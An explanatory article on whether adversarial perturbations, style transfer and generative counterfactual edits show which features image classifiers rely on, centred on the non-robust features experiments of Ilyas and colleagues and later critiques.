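# Do adversarial and style-transfer edits reveal the features image classifiers use?

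## Classifiers, features and three kinds of image edit

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "ostrich" or "school bus". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on millions of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network gives the right label to most of a large set of example pictures. Nobody specifies what distinguishes an ostrich from a bus. The network learns to use some properties of the pictures that separate the classes, but the people who trained it do not know which ones.

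One way to find out which features an image classifier uses is to edit a picture until the classifier's answer changes, then look at what the edit altered. Researchers have tried this with changes too small for people to notice, with photographs repainted in the texture of something else, and more recently with realistic alterations made by generative models, which are networks built to produce believable images. Researchers disagree about what a changed answer proves, partly because they apply the words "feature" and "use" loosely.

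### From pixels to scores

A classifier takes a list of numbers as input. For ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used in much of this research, a typical input is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers, scaled here from 0 to 1. The network passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to them. The results are called the layer's activations. The last layer produces one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

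*Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, Law and Russell) expresses the classifier's decision as a margin, which is the score of the current class minus the highest score among the other classes. An edit changes the prediction exactly when it pushes this single number below zero, and many different changes to the 150,528 input values can do that.

### What counts as a feature

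From here on, "feature" means a pattern in the data, specifically a measurable property of an image that carries information about its class. Examples include a zebra's stripes and a faint regularity in the pixel values that no person has noticed.

Other writers use "feature" for something inside the network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several candidates, including individual neurons, directions, and the nodes of circuits. A direction is a fixed set of weights on a layer's activations, and the weighted sum measures how strongly something is present in the image. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave early evidence that single neurons are no easier to interpret than random directions. The images that scored highest along a random direction looked just as coherent as a group (handwritten digits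 with the same rounded stroke, for instance) as the images that most activated a single neuron. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) combines the two senses by treating a feature as a pattern in the input that a particular layer encodes as a direction.

In everyday speech a feature is something a person can name, like a beak or a beard, but the patterns a network encodes may not match the things people can name. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), which concerns language models, reports many internal features whose labels did not match what the features did, and cautions that being able to label a feature does not show that the label describes its role in the computation. A classifier may also depend on patterns for which people have no word. The main candidates are the non-robust features discussed in the next section, which predict the class but which a tiny perturbation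 can reverse.

### Reliance and preference

A classifier relies on a feature to the degree that its predictions change when only that feature in the image changes. This reliance is causal, so a correlation between the feature and the predictions cannot establish it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets the same kind of test for features inside a network, where increasing or suppressing a feature should alter the behaviour associated with the concept it represents.

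Preference, unlike reliance, is about which of two cues wins when they point to different classes. Suppose a classifier's margin for "cat" over "elephant" is $3s + 2t$, where $s$ is $+1$ for a cat's outline and $-1$ for an elephant's, and $t$ is $+1$ for fur and $-1$ for elephant hide. A cat's outline filled with elephant hide gets a margin of $3 - 2 = 1$, so the answer is "cat". Shape wins every such conflict, and a measure of preference would put shape at 100 percent. But the classifier also relies on texture. Replacing fur with hide cuts the margin of an ordinary cat picture from 5 to 1, and if blur has halved the contribution of the outline, the same replacement takes the margin from 3.5 to $-0.5$ and flips the answer. The best-known style-transfer experiment, which pairs the shape of one class with the texture of another, measures preference, so its percentages don't show how much the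 classifier relies on the losing cue.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image's pixels, too small for people to notice, computed to change a classifier's prediction. In the original search, Szegedy and colleagues took an image $x$ and a wrong label, and looked for the change $r$ of smallest length that makes the classifier give $x + r$ that label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They found such a change for every image they tried on every network they studied. In one demonstration, an early deep network classified a set of photographs correctly but labelled all the perturbed versions "ostrich".

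Later work more often limits the size of the change and searches for the most damaging one within that limit. The usual limit on a change $\delta$ is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, so no pixel value may move by more than $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 4/255$, each value may move by up to four of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent the standard search method under this limit.

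1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within $\epsilon$ of it.
2. Compute the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the true class a low probability, and its gradient with respect to the pixels. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value went up.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step $\alpha$: up where the gradient is positive, down where it is negative.
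4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original or left the valid range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising.

In symbols,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right),$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection, $L$ the loss, $\theta$ the weights and $y$ the true class. (The loss goes up, despite the name; the descent is on its negative.) A single step of size $\epsilon$ is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had introduced earlier. To reach one particular wrong class, the search lowers the loss for that class instead.

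Working with handwritten digits and small photographs, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points for a few images. The loss levelled off after a small number of steps and finished at nearly the same value each time. But the resulting perturbations were about as far apart as random points within the limit, at angles close to 90 degrees. They were studying security, where only the damage matters. The result is a problem for anyone who wants an explanation, because one image has a vast number of equally effective perturbations that look almost unrelated pixel by pixel. If these perturbations reveal something about the classifier, it must lie in whatever small component they share.

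### Style transfer

Style transfer redraws one image with the colours and local patterns of another while keeping its layout. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2016), in *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, did this with the help of VGG, a network that others had trained to recognise objects. Each layer of VGG applies a set of filters at every position in the image. To capture the content of a photograph, they recorded the activations at one fairly deep layer in a matrix $P$, with a row for each filter and a column for each position. They then took an image of random noise, with activations $F$ at the same layer, and measured the content loss

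$$L_{\text{content}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}(F_{ij} - P_{ij})^2.$$

To describe style without layout, Gatys and colleagues used the Gram matrix, $G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$, which multiplies the activations of filters $i$ and $j$ at each position $k$ and adds up the products. If one filter responds to orange and another to diagonal stripes, a large entry for that pair means that orange and diagonal stripes tend to occur together. The entry doesn't record where they occur, because it sums over all positions. The style loss adds up the squared differences between the Gram matrices of the new image and the style image over five layers. The algorithm then adjusts the pixels of the new image, which starts as noise, to reduce $\alpha L_{\text{content}} + \beta L_{\text{style}}$, with $\alpha/\beta$ around one thousandth in most of their examples.

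Style transfer does not involve the classifier under study: no term in the loss rewards a changed prediction, and the experimenter fixes the edit before checking what the classifier predicts. The edit therefore cannot have been chosen to exploit a weakness in the classifier. But it is very broad, changing colours, edges and fine texture together. Gatys and colleagues concede that content and style "cannot be completely disentangled", and with a strong weight on style, hardly any of the photograph survives. The separation also depends on VGG, because "content" here means the activations of one layer in that network, which is not quite what a person means by the shape of an object.

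### Counterfactual edits

A counterfactual edit is a visible, realistic change to an image that changes the prediction. Ideally it is also the smallest such change. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the usual version as

$$\min_{\tilde{x}}\; d(x, \tilde{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\tilde{x}) < 0 \;\text{ and }\; \tilde{x} \in \mathcal{M},$$

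where $d$ measures distance, $f$ is positive for the original class, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of realistic images. In one of their illustrations a classifier moves a face from "blond" to "non-blond" when the hair darkens. It also does so when a beard appears, which is the sort of dependence a developer would want to know about.

Nobody has a formula for $\mathcal{M}$, so a generative model stands in for it. In the method of Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, an encoder compresses the image into a short list of numbers $z$ and a generator $\mathcal{G}$ turns $z$ back into an image. The search then changes $z$ and leaves the pixels to the generator:

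$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\nabla_z f(\mathcal{G}(z)),$$

where $f$ is now the score that the search is trying to raise and $\eta$ is the step size. It stops when the score reaches its target. For handwritten digits they used 64 numbers in place of 784 pixels. In one case the classifier had taken a 6 for a 0, and the edit lengthened the stroke at the top left until the answer became 6. Anyone can read that edit. Photographs demand much stronger generators, which is why recent methods have turned to diffusion models, networks that build an image by removing noise step by step.

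### One search under different constraints

Put side by side, the adversarial and the counterfactual search look suspiciously alike. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives the single problem behind both:

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x, x') + \lambda\, d'(f(x'), y_{\text{des}}).$$

The new input $x'$ should stay close to the original input, the classifier's output should be close to the desired answer $y_{\text{des}}$, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of these two goals. Style transfer does not fit this formula because it has no desired answer.

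*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an early proposal to explain automated decisions with counterfactuals, calls an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". It criticises the distance measures that attacks use for favouring small changes to many variables over large changes to a few, and it suggests that the resulting images lie slightly outside the space of real ones. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial perturbations are formally equivalent and differ only in meaning. A loan applicant can understand "if your salary had been higher", but there is no comparable sentence for a change to 150,528 pixel values.

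Freiesleben disagrees. If a classifier were always right, he argues, a search for the image nearest to a given 3 that it labels 9 would return a real 9 that resembles the 3. That image is a counterfactual, but it is not an adversarial example because the classifier has labelled it correctly. He concludes that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. He also draws a less important distinction, that a counterfactual must be the nearest input with a different prediction, whereas an adversarial example only has to be near enough for the attacker's purpose.

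The argument shows that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are different concepts, but it helps less with real classifiers of photographs, for a reason Freiesleben himself gives. Training pictures fill a tiny part of the space of possible inputs and lie far apart, so the classifier is very probably unreliable on the nearest image with a different prediction. By his definitions, that image is both a counterfactual and an adversarial example. Neither definition mentions realism or visibility, which he treats as optional aims that a user can pursue through the choice of distance and extra constraints. However, how much an edit reveals about what a classifier uses depends mostly on whether the edit is realistic and visible.

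Even requiring an edit to be realistic does not by itself make it an explanation rather than an attack. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compared counterfactual methods with adversarial attacks on tables of data, such as loan records. Where the scoring function is locally linear with weights $w$, a popular counterfactual method and two well-known attacks return the same change for suitable settings, which is a multiple of $w$ just long enough to reach the target score. The paper also compared a counterfactual method and an attack that both search inside a generative model, which can keep edits realistic. The two methods have identical objectives if they use the same generator and encoder and no variables are held fixed.

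### Why the smallest edit can be unreadable

A classifier much simpler than any in practical use shows what goes wrong when distance means distance in pixels. Suppose the margin between two classes is a plain weighted sum of the 150,528 pixel values, with weights whose average size, ignoring sign, is 0.001. Move every value by 4/255, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the shift in the score is the product of the number of inputs, the average weight and the step:

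$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{4}{255} \approx 2.4.$$

If the logistic function converts the margin into a probability, a shift of 2.4 toward the other class takes a prediction from 77 percent confidence in one class to 77 percent in the other. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights are equally large, the typical shift is about 0.006. Changing just 1 percent of the values, with average weights, through the full range from 0 to 1 moves the score by only 1.5 and leaves a glaring patch. When the change to each pixel is limited, the most efficient edit is spread over the whole picture.

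This perturbation is in one respect a perfect explanation, because it contains the sign of every weight in the classifier, but it is useless to a person. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with a real linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6 percent error rate. Adding the sign pattern at $\epsilon = 0.25$ raised the error rate to 99 percent, and they remarked that a human observer would not readily connect the pattern with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

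Deep networks are not linear, and how far the example applies to them is contested. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks are linear enough for the same sum to explain their weakness. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at their edges, and the adversarial image lay many pieces away from the original, which contradicts the idea that a single linear region surrounds each picture. Elliott and colleagues point to a further mechanism, in which successive layers multiply the effect of a carefully chosen small change. The linear case therefore cannot fully explain adversarial perturbations in deep networks, but it does prove that an edit can expose exactly what a classifier depends on without a person learning anything from it.

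### The inference under test

When an edit made by any of these methods flips the prediction, it is natural to infer that the classifier uses what the edit changed. This inference can fail in three ways.

The change may be impossible to interpret, as in the linear example. In practice, the smallest edit that changes how a classifier labels a picture of a bird scatters changes across the image, though one might hope, as Elliott and colleagues put it, that it would alter the bird. The classifier may then use the features that the edit changed, but nobody can say what those features are.

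An edit may also change several features at once. If the hair darkens, a beard appears and the background brightens, the flip does not show which changes mattered, or whether any was irrelevant. Freiesleben gives an example from lending in which two altered applications both succeed and differ only in that one also changes the applicant's gender. The model ignores gender, but an applicant who saw only the version with the gender change would think it was a cause. Style transfer is especially prone to this problem. Requiring the smallest edit does not always solve it. Bender and colleagues imagine a face already on the border between "smiling" and "serious", where the smallest edit that flips the label may faintly alter a mix of unrelated pixels. They would prefer an edit that clearly changes the mouth and nothing else.

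The edit may instead exploit a quirk in the classifier's score near one image. The score can dip there for no reason that holds elsewhere, and a search that lowers the score step by step easily finds such dips. Bender and colleagues warn that these dips also occur among realistic images, and that most existing counterfactual methods have no safeguard against them. Relying on a feature means that changing it affects predictions across many images, so after an edit flips the prediction for one image, researchers need to make the same change to other images and check whether their scores move the same way.

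## Networks trained on mislabelled adversarial images

A perturbation can change a classifier's answer by exploiting a quirk of that one network, or by adding a faint trace of something that real pictures of the new class share. People can't tell which by looking at the perturbation. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They perturbed every picture in a training set towards some class, usually a wrong one, relabelled the picture with that class, and trained a new network on the result. If perturbations towards "cat" only exploited quirks of the original network, the new network would learn nothing about cats from them. But the new networks recognised many unperturbed cats, even in a version of the experiment where no picture of a cat was labelled "cat".

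This is the main evidence that adversarial perturbations carry features of the data. It is less clear how far this evidence supports the further claim that ordinary classifiers use those features.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues state their definitions for two classes, with the label $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$. A feature $f$ is any function that turns an image into a number, shifted and scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

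$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \ge \rho.$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation survives an attack:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $\mathcal{D}$, $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and the infimum gives the value under the most damaging perturbation of each image. A useful, non-robust feature has an average clearly above zero on ordinary images, but under attack the average falls below zero, so the feature on average indicates the wrong class.

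A very useful feature can be non-robust. For example, suppose a coarse measurement of animal photographs averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A fine measurement averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The sign of the coarse measurement correctly classifies 84 percent of the pictures, and the sign of the fine one 98 percent. After scaling, their usefulness is 0.71 and 0.89. If an attacker can shift each measurement by up to 0.2, the coarse one's usefulness drops to 0.57 and the fine one's to −0.89, because the shift moves a typical cat's fine measurement from 0.1 to −0.1, the original average for dogs.

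Standard training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier gains by using the fine measurement. Robust training computes the loss after the worst allowed perturbation, so relying on the fine measurement raises the loss. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a version of the problem in which each class follows a bell curve. They prove that robust training still learns the true class averages but treats the measurements as more spread out than they are. The extra spread hardly affects a coarse measurement but makes a fine one nearly useless for telling the classes apart.

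"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" treats the activations of a deep network's last layer before the scores as the features the network uses, since each score is a weighted sum of those activations.

### Filtering a training set through a robust classifier

If non-robust features in the pictures cause adversarial vulnerability, removing them from the training set should produce a less vulnerable network without any robust training. Ilyas and colleagues could not remove them directly, so they used a robust classifier as a filter. For every training image $x$ with label $y$, they drew another training image at random, whatever its class, and changed its pixels step by step to solve

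$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2,$$

where $g$ gives the robust classifier's last-layer activations. The finished image $x_r$ kept the label $y$. The random starting image is essential. Anything that the robust classifier ignores should stay roughly as it was in the starting image, whose class has no relation to $y$, so it cannot help a network to learn the label. As a control they repeated the procedure with the activations of a standard classifier.

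They then trained networks in the standard way on both sets and tested them on ordinary images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The columns headed $\epsilon$ give accuracy under attack, where $\epsilon$ is the maximum length of the perturbation (the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values).

| Training images and method | No attack | $\epsilon = 0.25$ | $\epsilon = 0.5$ |
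|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, robust training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robustified, standard training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control, standard training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robustified set produced a partly robust network, and the control shows that the matching procedure alone does not do this. The control images mostly look like the random images they started from, so their labels seem wrong to a person. Even so, a network trained on them classified ordinary photographs almost as well as one trained on the real training set.

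A network trained on the robustified set gains only part of the robustness of the classifier used to make the set. At $\epsilon = 0.25$ it withstood attacks on 77 percent of its own training pictures, 62 percent of new pictures made by the same procedure and 48 percent of ordinary ones, so some of the loss comes from the difference between filtered and ordinary images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ they measured robust accuracy of about 19 percent, close to the original figure. When they instead limited the change in each pixel value to 4/255, it was about 12 percent, and they concluded that the robustness was largely illusory. That conclusion seems too harsh for the kind of perturbation used in the original experiment, but their results do undercut the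 idea that the data alone determine whether a network is vulnerable.

### Labels that only the perturbation supports

For the central experiment, Ilyas and colleagues first trained a standard classifier $C$. For each training image $x$ they chose a target class $t$ and searched for

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} L_C(x', t),$$

the nearby image with the lowest loss for the target. They used projected gradient descent, with 100 steps per image, and gave $x_{\text{adv}}$ the label $t$. The limit was 0.5 for CIFAR-10, which, spread evenly over an image, comes to about two of the 255 brightness steps per value. It was 3 for Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet that they had sorted into nine groups such as dogs, birds and insects.

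They built two training sets in this way. For the random-target set, they chose each image's target class at random. For the fixed-target set, they always used the class after the true one on the list, so with CIFAR-10's usual order every cat is labelled "deer" and every deer "dog". They then trained networks on each set and tested them on the ordinary test images with their correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
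|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10 percent on CIFAR-10. On Restricted ImageNet, a network that always answered "dog" could score about 58 percent, because dogs make up 118 of the 203 original classes in it. But neither training set encourages that answer, because random targets make all nine labels about equally common and the fixed-target set gives every picture of a dog some other label. The CIFAR-10 networks also scored 55 percent (random-target) and 44 percent (fixed-target) on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of test pictures, so their accuracy was not merely due to some peculiarity of the usual test set.

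The fixed-target set is the stricter test because its visible content is misleading. In the random-target set, a cat's ears and fur are almost unrelated to the label, so a network can ignore them without losing accuracy. In the fixed-target set, they predict the label "deer" perfectly. A network that learned this rule would call every ordinary cat a deer and score close to zero. Any accuracy the network reaches on ordinary images is therefore despite a strong and consistent association between visible features and wrong labels in its training data.

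Ilyas and colleagues measured this pull by also scoring the fixed-target network against the shifted labels. It gave ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures their true class 43.7 percent of the time and the next class 16.2 percent of the time, so it followed the faint patterns in the perturbations more often than the visible content. In the terms set out earlier, this measures preference, but only for a network with unusual training. The attack had given the faint patterns as much influence on classification as the perturbation limit allowed, so they were probably stronger and more regular in the training pictures than in ordinary photographs. We therefore cannot infer from this split how a classifier trained on ordinary pictures would weigh faint patterns against visible content.

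A further control computed the perturbations with a robust classifier instead of a standard one. A network trained on the resulting fixed-target set scored 5.8 percent on the true labels and 65.5 percent on the shifted ones, as expected if it had learned from ears and fur. Evidently, a network learns to predict the true labels from slightly altered, mislabelled images only when the perturbations come from a classifier that small changes can fool.

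### Faint traces of robust features

When the perturbations came from a robust classifier, a network trained on the random-target set still reached 25.2 percent accuracy, well above guessing. This suggests that small perturbations can also teach a network about robust features.

*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics of the same group's original paper, explains how a network trained on randomly mislabelled adversarial images can still learn a rule that works on ordinary pictures. In its example, a feature equals 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and the attacker can move it by at most 0.1. The feature is very robust, because so small a change cannot make a cat's value resemble a dog's. With random targets, half the cats are labelled "cat" and moved up to 1.1, and the other half are labelled "dog" and moved down to 0.9. Dogs end up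 at −0.9 when labelled "cat" and at −1.1 when labelled "dog". The feature therefore averages 0.1 among pictures labelled "cat" and −0.1 among pictures labelled "dog". A network can learn from this difference that higher values mean "cat", a rule that is always right on ordinary pictures.

With fixed targets, the same nudge leaves every cat image with a feature value of 0.9 and the label "dog", and every dog image with a value of −0.9 and the label "cat". A network that uses this feature therefore learns the wrong rule, that positive values mean "dog" and negative values mean "cat".

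In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much this matters. The online machine-learning journal Distill published his comment in a set of responses to the paper. He trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and used its ten weighted sums of pixel values, one per class, as his features. The weights determine how much a perturbation of a given length can change a weighted sum, so he could prove that the features were robust instead of testing them against attacks. He then trained a new linear classifier on the random-target set, using only those ten numbers for each image. It scored 23.5 percent on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. A classifier trained the same way on the fixed-target set scored 6.81 percent, which is worse than guessing.

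Goh presents the first result as 23.5 percent "out of 88%", but that total appears to come from the wrong dataset. His features and test images come from CIFAR-10, where the random-target figure is 63.3 percent, while the 87.9 percent is for Restricted ImageNet. Comparing the 23.5 percent from robust cues alone with the full network's 63.3 percent makes leakage look more serious than his own comparison does. He calls his figure a weak lower bound, since a deep robust network might supply better features than ten weighted sums. The 23.5 percent also can't be read as a share of the 63.3 percent, because a network with access to every feature may use these ten differently.

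Goh proved that his ten features were robust to perturbations of length 0.25, but the perturbations in the training sets could be twice as long. In principle, a feature could be robust to the shorter perturbations but not the longer ones. However, if the attack had reversed the ten features, they would have pointed to the right answers in the fixed-target set, and the 6.81 percent accuracy indicates that they still pointed to the wrong ones.

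Goh advises caution about the random-target result but thinks non-robust features plausibly account for most of the fixed-target accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues call Goh's concern valid and say it was one of the main reasons they built the fixed-target set. The fixed-target accuracies of 43.7 and 64.4 percent are therefore the ones to rely on, rather than the higher random-target figure of 87.9 percent.

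### Two ways to be non-robust

A separate comment deals with the definition itself. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, asks what a useful, non-robust feature might look like in the simplest setting, where a feature is a weighted sum of pixel values with weights $a$. Its usefulness under attack then splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\right] = \mathbb{E}[y f(x)] - \epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}.$$

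The first term on the right is the ordinary usefulness. In the second, $\|a\|_*$ measures how far a perturbation of unit size can move the weighted sum, and $\|a\|_\Sigma$ measures how much that sum varies over real images. An attack therefore reduces usefulness most along directions in which real images vary little. For the fine measurement in the cat and dog example, the second term is 1.79, twice the usefulness of 0.89, so the attack reverses the sign of the usefulness without changing its size.

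Goh applied the formula to pictures of trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10. He split the variation among the pictures into directions, ranging from broad patterns that vary a lot between pictures to fine-grained ones that vary very little. The fine-grained directions were less robust, as the formula implies, but they were also less useful. No single direction was both useful and non-robust, so he had to combine directions to build such features.

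In one construction he added up many of the fine-grained directions, each with a plus or minus sign depending on whether it was associated with trucks or frogs. Each direction carries very little information, but the sum is informative because the errors partly cancel. The sum is also fragile because an attacker can push all the directions at once. This construction is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind, and it resembles the earlier linear example in which 150,528 tiny pixel changes added up to a large change in the score.

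In the other construction, he combined a useful, robust direction with a useless, non-robust one. Suppose the robust part has a usefulness of 0.7 and hardly moves under attack, while the useless part has a usefulness of 0, which an attacker can lower by 2. Their scaled average has a usefulness of about 0.5 on ordinary images and about −0.9 under attack. The definition counts this average as a useful, non-robust feature, even though all its information about the class is robust and the attack changes only noise.

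This is a flaw in the definition because a classifier might satisfy the formal claim about non-robust features without using any fragile information. Engstrom and colleagues accept that their framework allows this, but respond with results from the fixed-target experiment. If a feature were blended, the attack would flip the useless part and leave the robust part paired with the wrong label. A network trained on such images would learn to misclassify ordinary images, but the actual networks classified them correctly far more often than chance. Goh also notes that the experiment separates the two cases, although the definition does not, and he considers finding a definition that does so an open problem.

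### From the new network back to the original classifier

The network that scored 43.7 percent was trained on mislabelled adversarial images, after the classifier that the experiment was meant to explain. Inferring from its accuracy that standard classifiers use non-robust features requires showing that the perturbations contain patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures, that the original classifier responds to those patterns, and that it depends on them when it classifies ordinary pictures.

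The fixed-target result is good evidence for the patterns. Only the perturbations could have taught the new network to match images with the right labels, and it could then classify unperturbed pictures. However, *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) offers a geometric explanation that doesn't rely on features. It describes real images as lying on a thin surface, with the classifier's boundary running close to it and dipping just under the cats and just over the pictures of another class. It argues that an attack pushes each cat off the surface and across the boundary. A new network that learns to give the shifted cats the other label draws a boundary near them, which leaves the original cats on the far side, where the answer is "cat". The paper presents this as a simpler interpretation that does not necessarily contradict the one based on features.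 But if it is right, the perturbations would reflect where real images lie relative to a boundary, which would be hard to call a property of cats.

Another commenter in Distill, Eric Wallace, suggested that the effect might be distillation, in which a new network in effect copies an old one. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the effect also appears when the new network has a different architecture, so it cannot come from copying the weights. The remaining explanation is that the new network copies the old one's features, which is their own hypothesis. They give the example of a mediocre classifier that labels green pictures "frog". A network trained on its mistaken labels would learn to associate green with frogs, and would then classify some real frogs correctly because many frogs sit on green backgrounds. I think the reply works because copying a useless feature would not help the new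 network classify new photographs.

The original classifier responds to the patterns because the search kept only changes that lowered that classifier's loss for the target. Engstrom and colleagues contrast this with a case in which a classifier puts a large weight on a measurement that is useless on natural images. An attacker could exploit that weight just as easily, but a new network would learn nothing useful from the resulting perturbations. They do not claim that every perturbation works through useful features, and they accept Preetum Nakkiran's counterexample of perturbations that fool a network but from which a new one learns nothing. The experiment therefore does not show how much of any given perturbation consists of useful features and how much exploits the classifier's quirks.

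Evidence from transfer suggests that classifiers other than the one attacked also use these patterns. Ilyas and colleagues built a fixed-target set with ResNet-50 and trained five architectures on it. The architectures that learned most from the set were also the ones that ResNet-50's perturbations fooled most often when they were trained normally. This would be expected if the same features were responsible for both results, but a correlation across only five architectures is weak evidence.

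The evidence is weakest on whether classifiers rely on these patterns in ordinary pictures. A direct test would remove the patterns from ordinary photographs, leave everything else alone, and count how many of the original classifier's answers changed. The experiment with the robustified set comes closest, but it trains a new network on the filtered pictures. It therefore shows what a network can learn without the patterns, but not how removing them would affect an existing network.

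*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that networks limited to non-robust features reached 59 percent accuracy on PathMNIST, a set of medical images where guessing gives 11 percent. Networks that relied mainly on robust features reached 76 percent, and unrestricted networks reached 89 percent. Since training rewards accuracy, and the unrestricted networks gained 13 points over the mainly robust ones, they probably use non-robust features too. This evidence is indirect, because limiting a network to robust features may lower its accuracy for other reasons.

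### Training without labels

Li and colleagues argue that non-robust features should not be called useful, because a really useful feature should help under many ways of learning from images, as the features that people use presumably would. They therefore tested the filtered images with three kinds of self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on unlabelled images. In contrastive learning, the network learns to produce similar activations for altered copies of the same image. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden patches, and in diffusion modelling, it learns to remove added noise. After each kind of training, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's activations and measured its accuracy.

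Their measure of relative usefulness divides the accuracy $U$ that a network reaches after training on the filtered images by the accuracy it reaches after training on ordinary ones:

$$RU(g, \mathcal{D}, T) = \frac{U(g, \mathcal{D}, T)}{U(\mathcal{D}, T)},$$

where $g$ is now the filter that keeps one kind of feature and $T$ the learning method. The overall score is the lowest value across the three self-supervised methods and supervised training. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134. With supervised training alone, non-robust features still kept 0.645 of the ordinary accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet.

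Similarly, perturbations transferred well between architectures with supervised training but poorly between learning methods. In one test on CIFAR-10, an attack aimed at the contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5 to 70.3 percent, while an attack aimed at the classification loss lowered it to 0.8 percent. But when Li and colleagues simplified the contrastive attack to only push an image's activations away from their original values, accuracy fell to 33.2 percent. They acknowledge that the distinction between methods is not absolute.

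They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, and compare them to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in the training pictures of one class so that the network learns to associate the two. This comparison weakens their case on the question of what a classifier uses, because a classifier with a backdoor does rely on the mark, and an explanation that omitted it would be wrong. The comparison is also imperfect, because a planted mark predicts nothing in ordinary pictures, whereas the fixed-target networks were accurate on unaltered pictures.

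The low scores can also be explained by how the images were made. In the main tests, each non-robust image started as a random picture and still looks like it, but carries the label of a different picture. A network trained to fill in missing patches will learn about the visible picture, which makes up most of each patch. This training gives it little incentive to record a faint pattern that matters only because of the label. The scores show that these methods fail to pick up the pattern, but a supervised classifier could still depend on it heavily.

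Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as inherent to the data, and explain transfer by saying that independently trained classifiers learn the same ones. Li and colleagues revise this explanation by showing that the learning method also matters, and matters more than the architecture. A perturbation computed on a supervised classifier is therefore evidence about what training with labels extracts from images, but a poor guide to what a network with a different objective would learn.

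### What the patterns might be

The fixed-target experiment shows that perturbations contain information about the target class, but it does not identify that information. The patterns are tested only by training another network on them, and that network outputs only a class. Its accuracy of 43.7 percent could come from one strong pattern per class or from thousands of weak ones. The patterns could have a describable cause, such as the texture of fur at the finest scale, or they could be statistical regularities without one.

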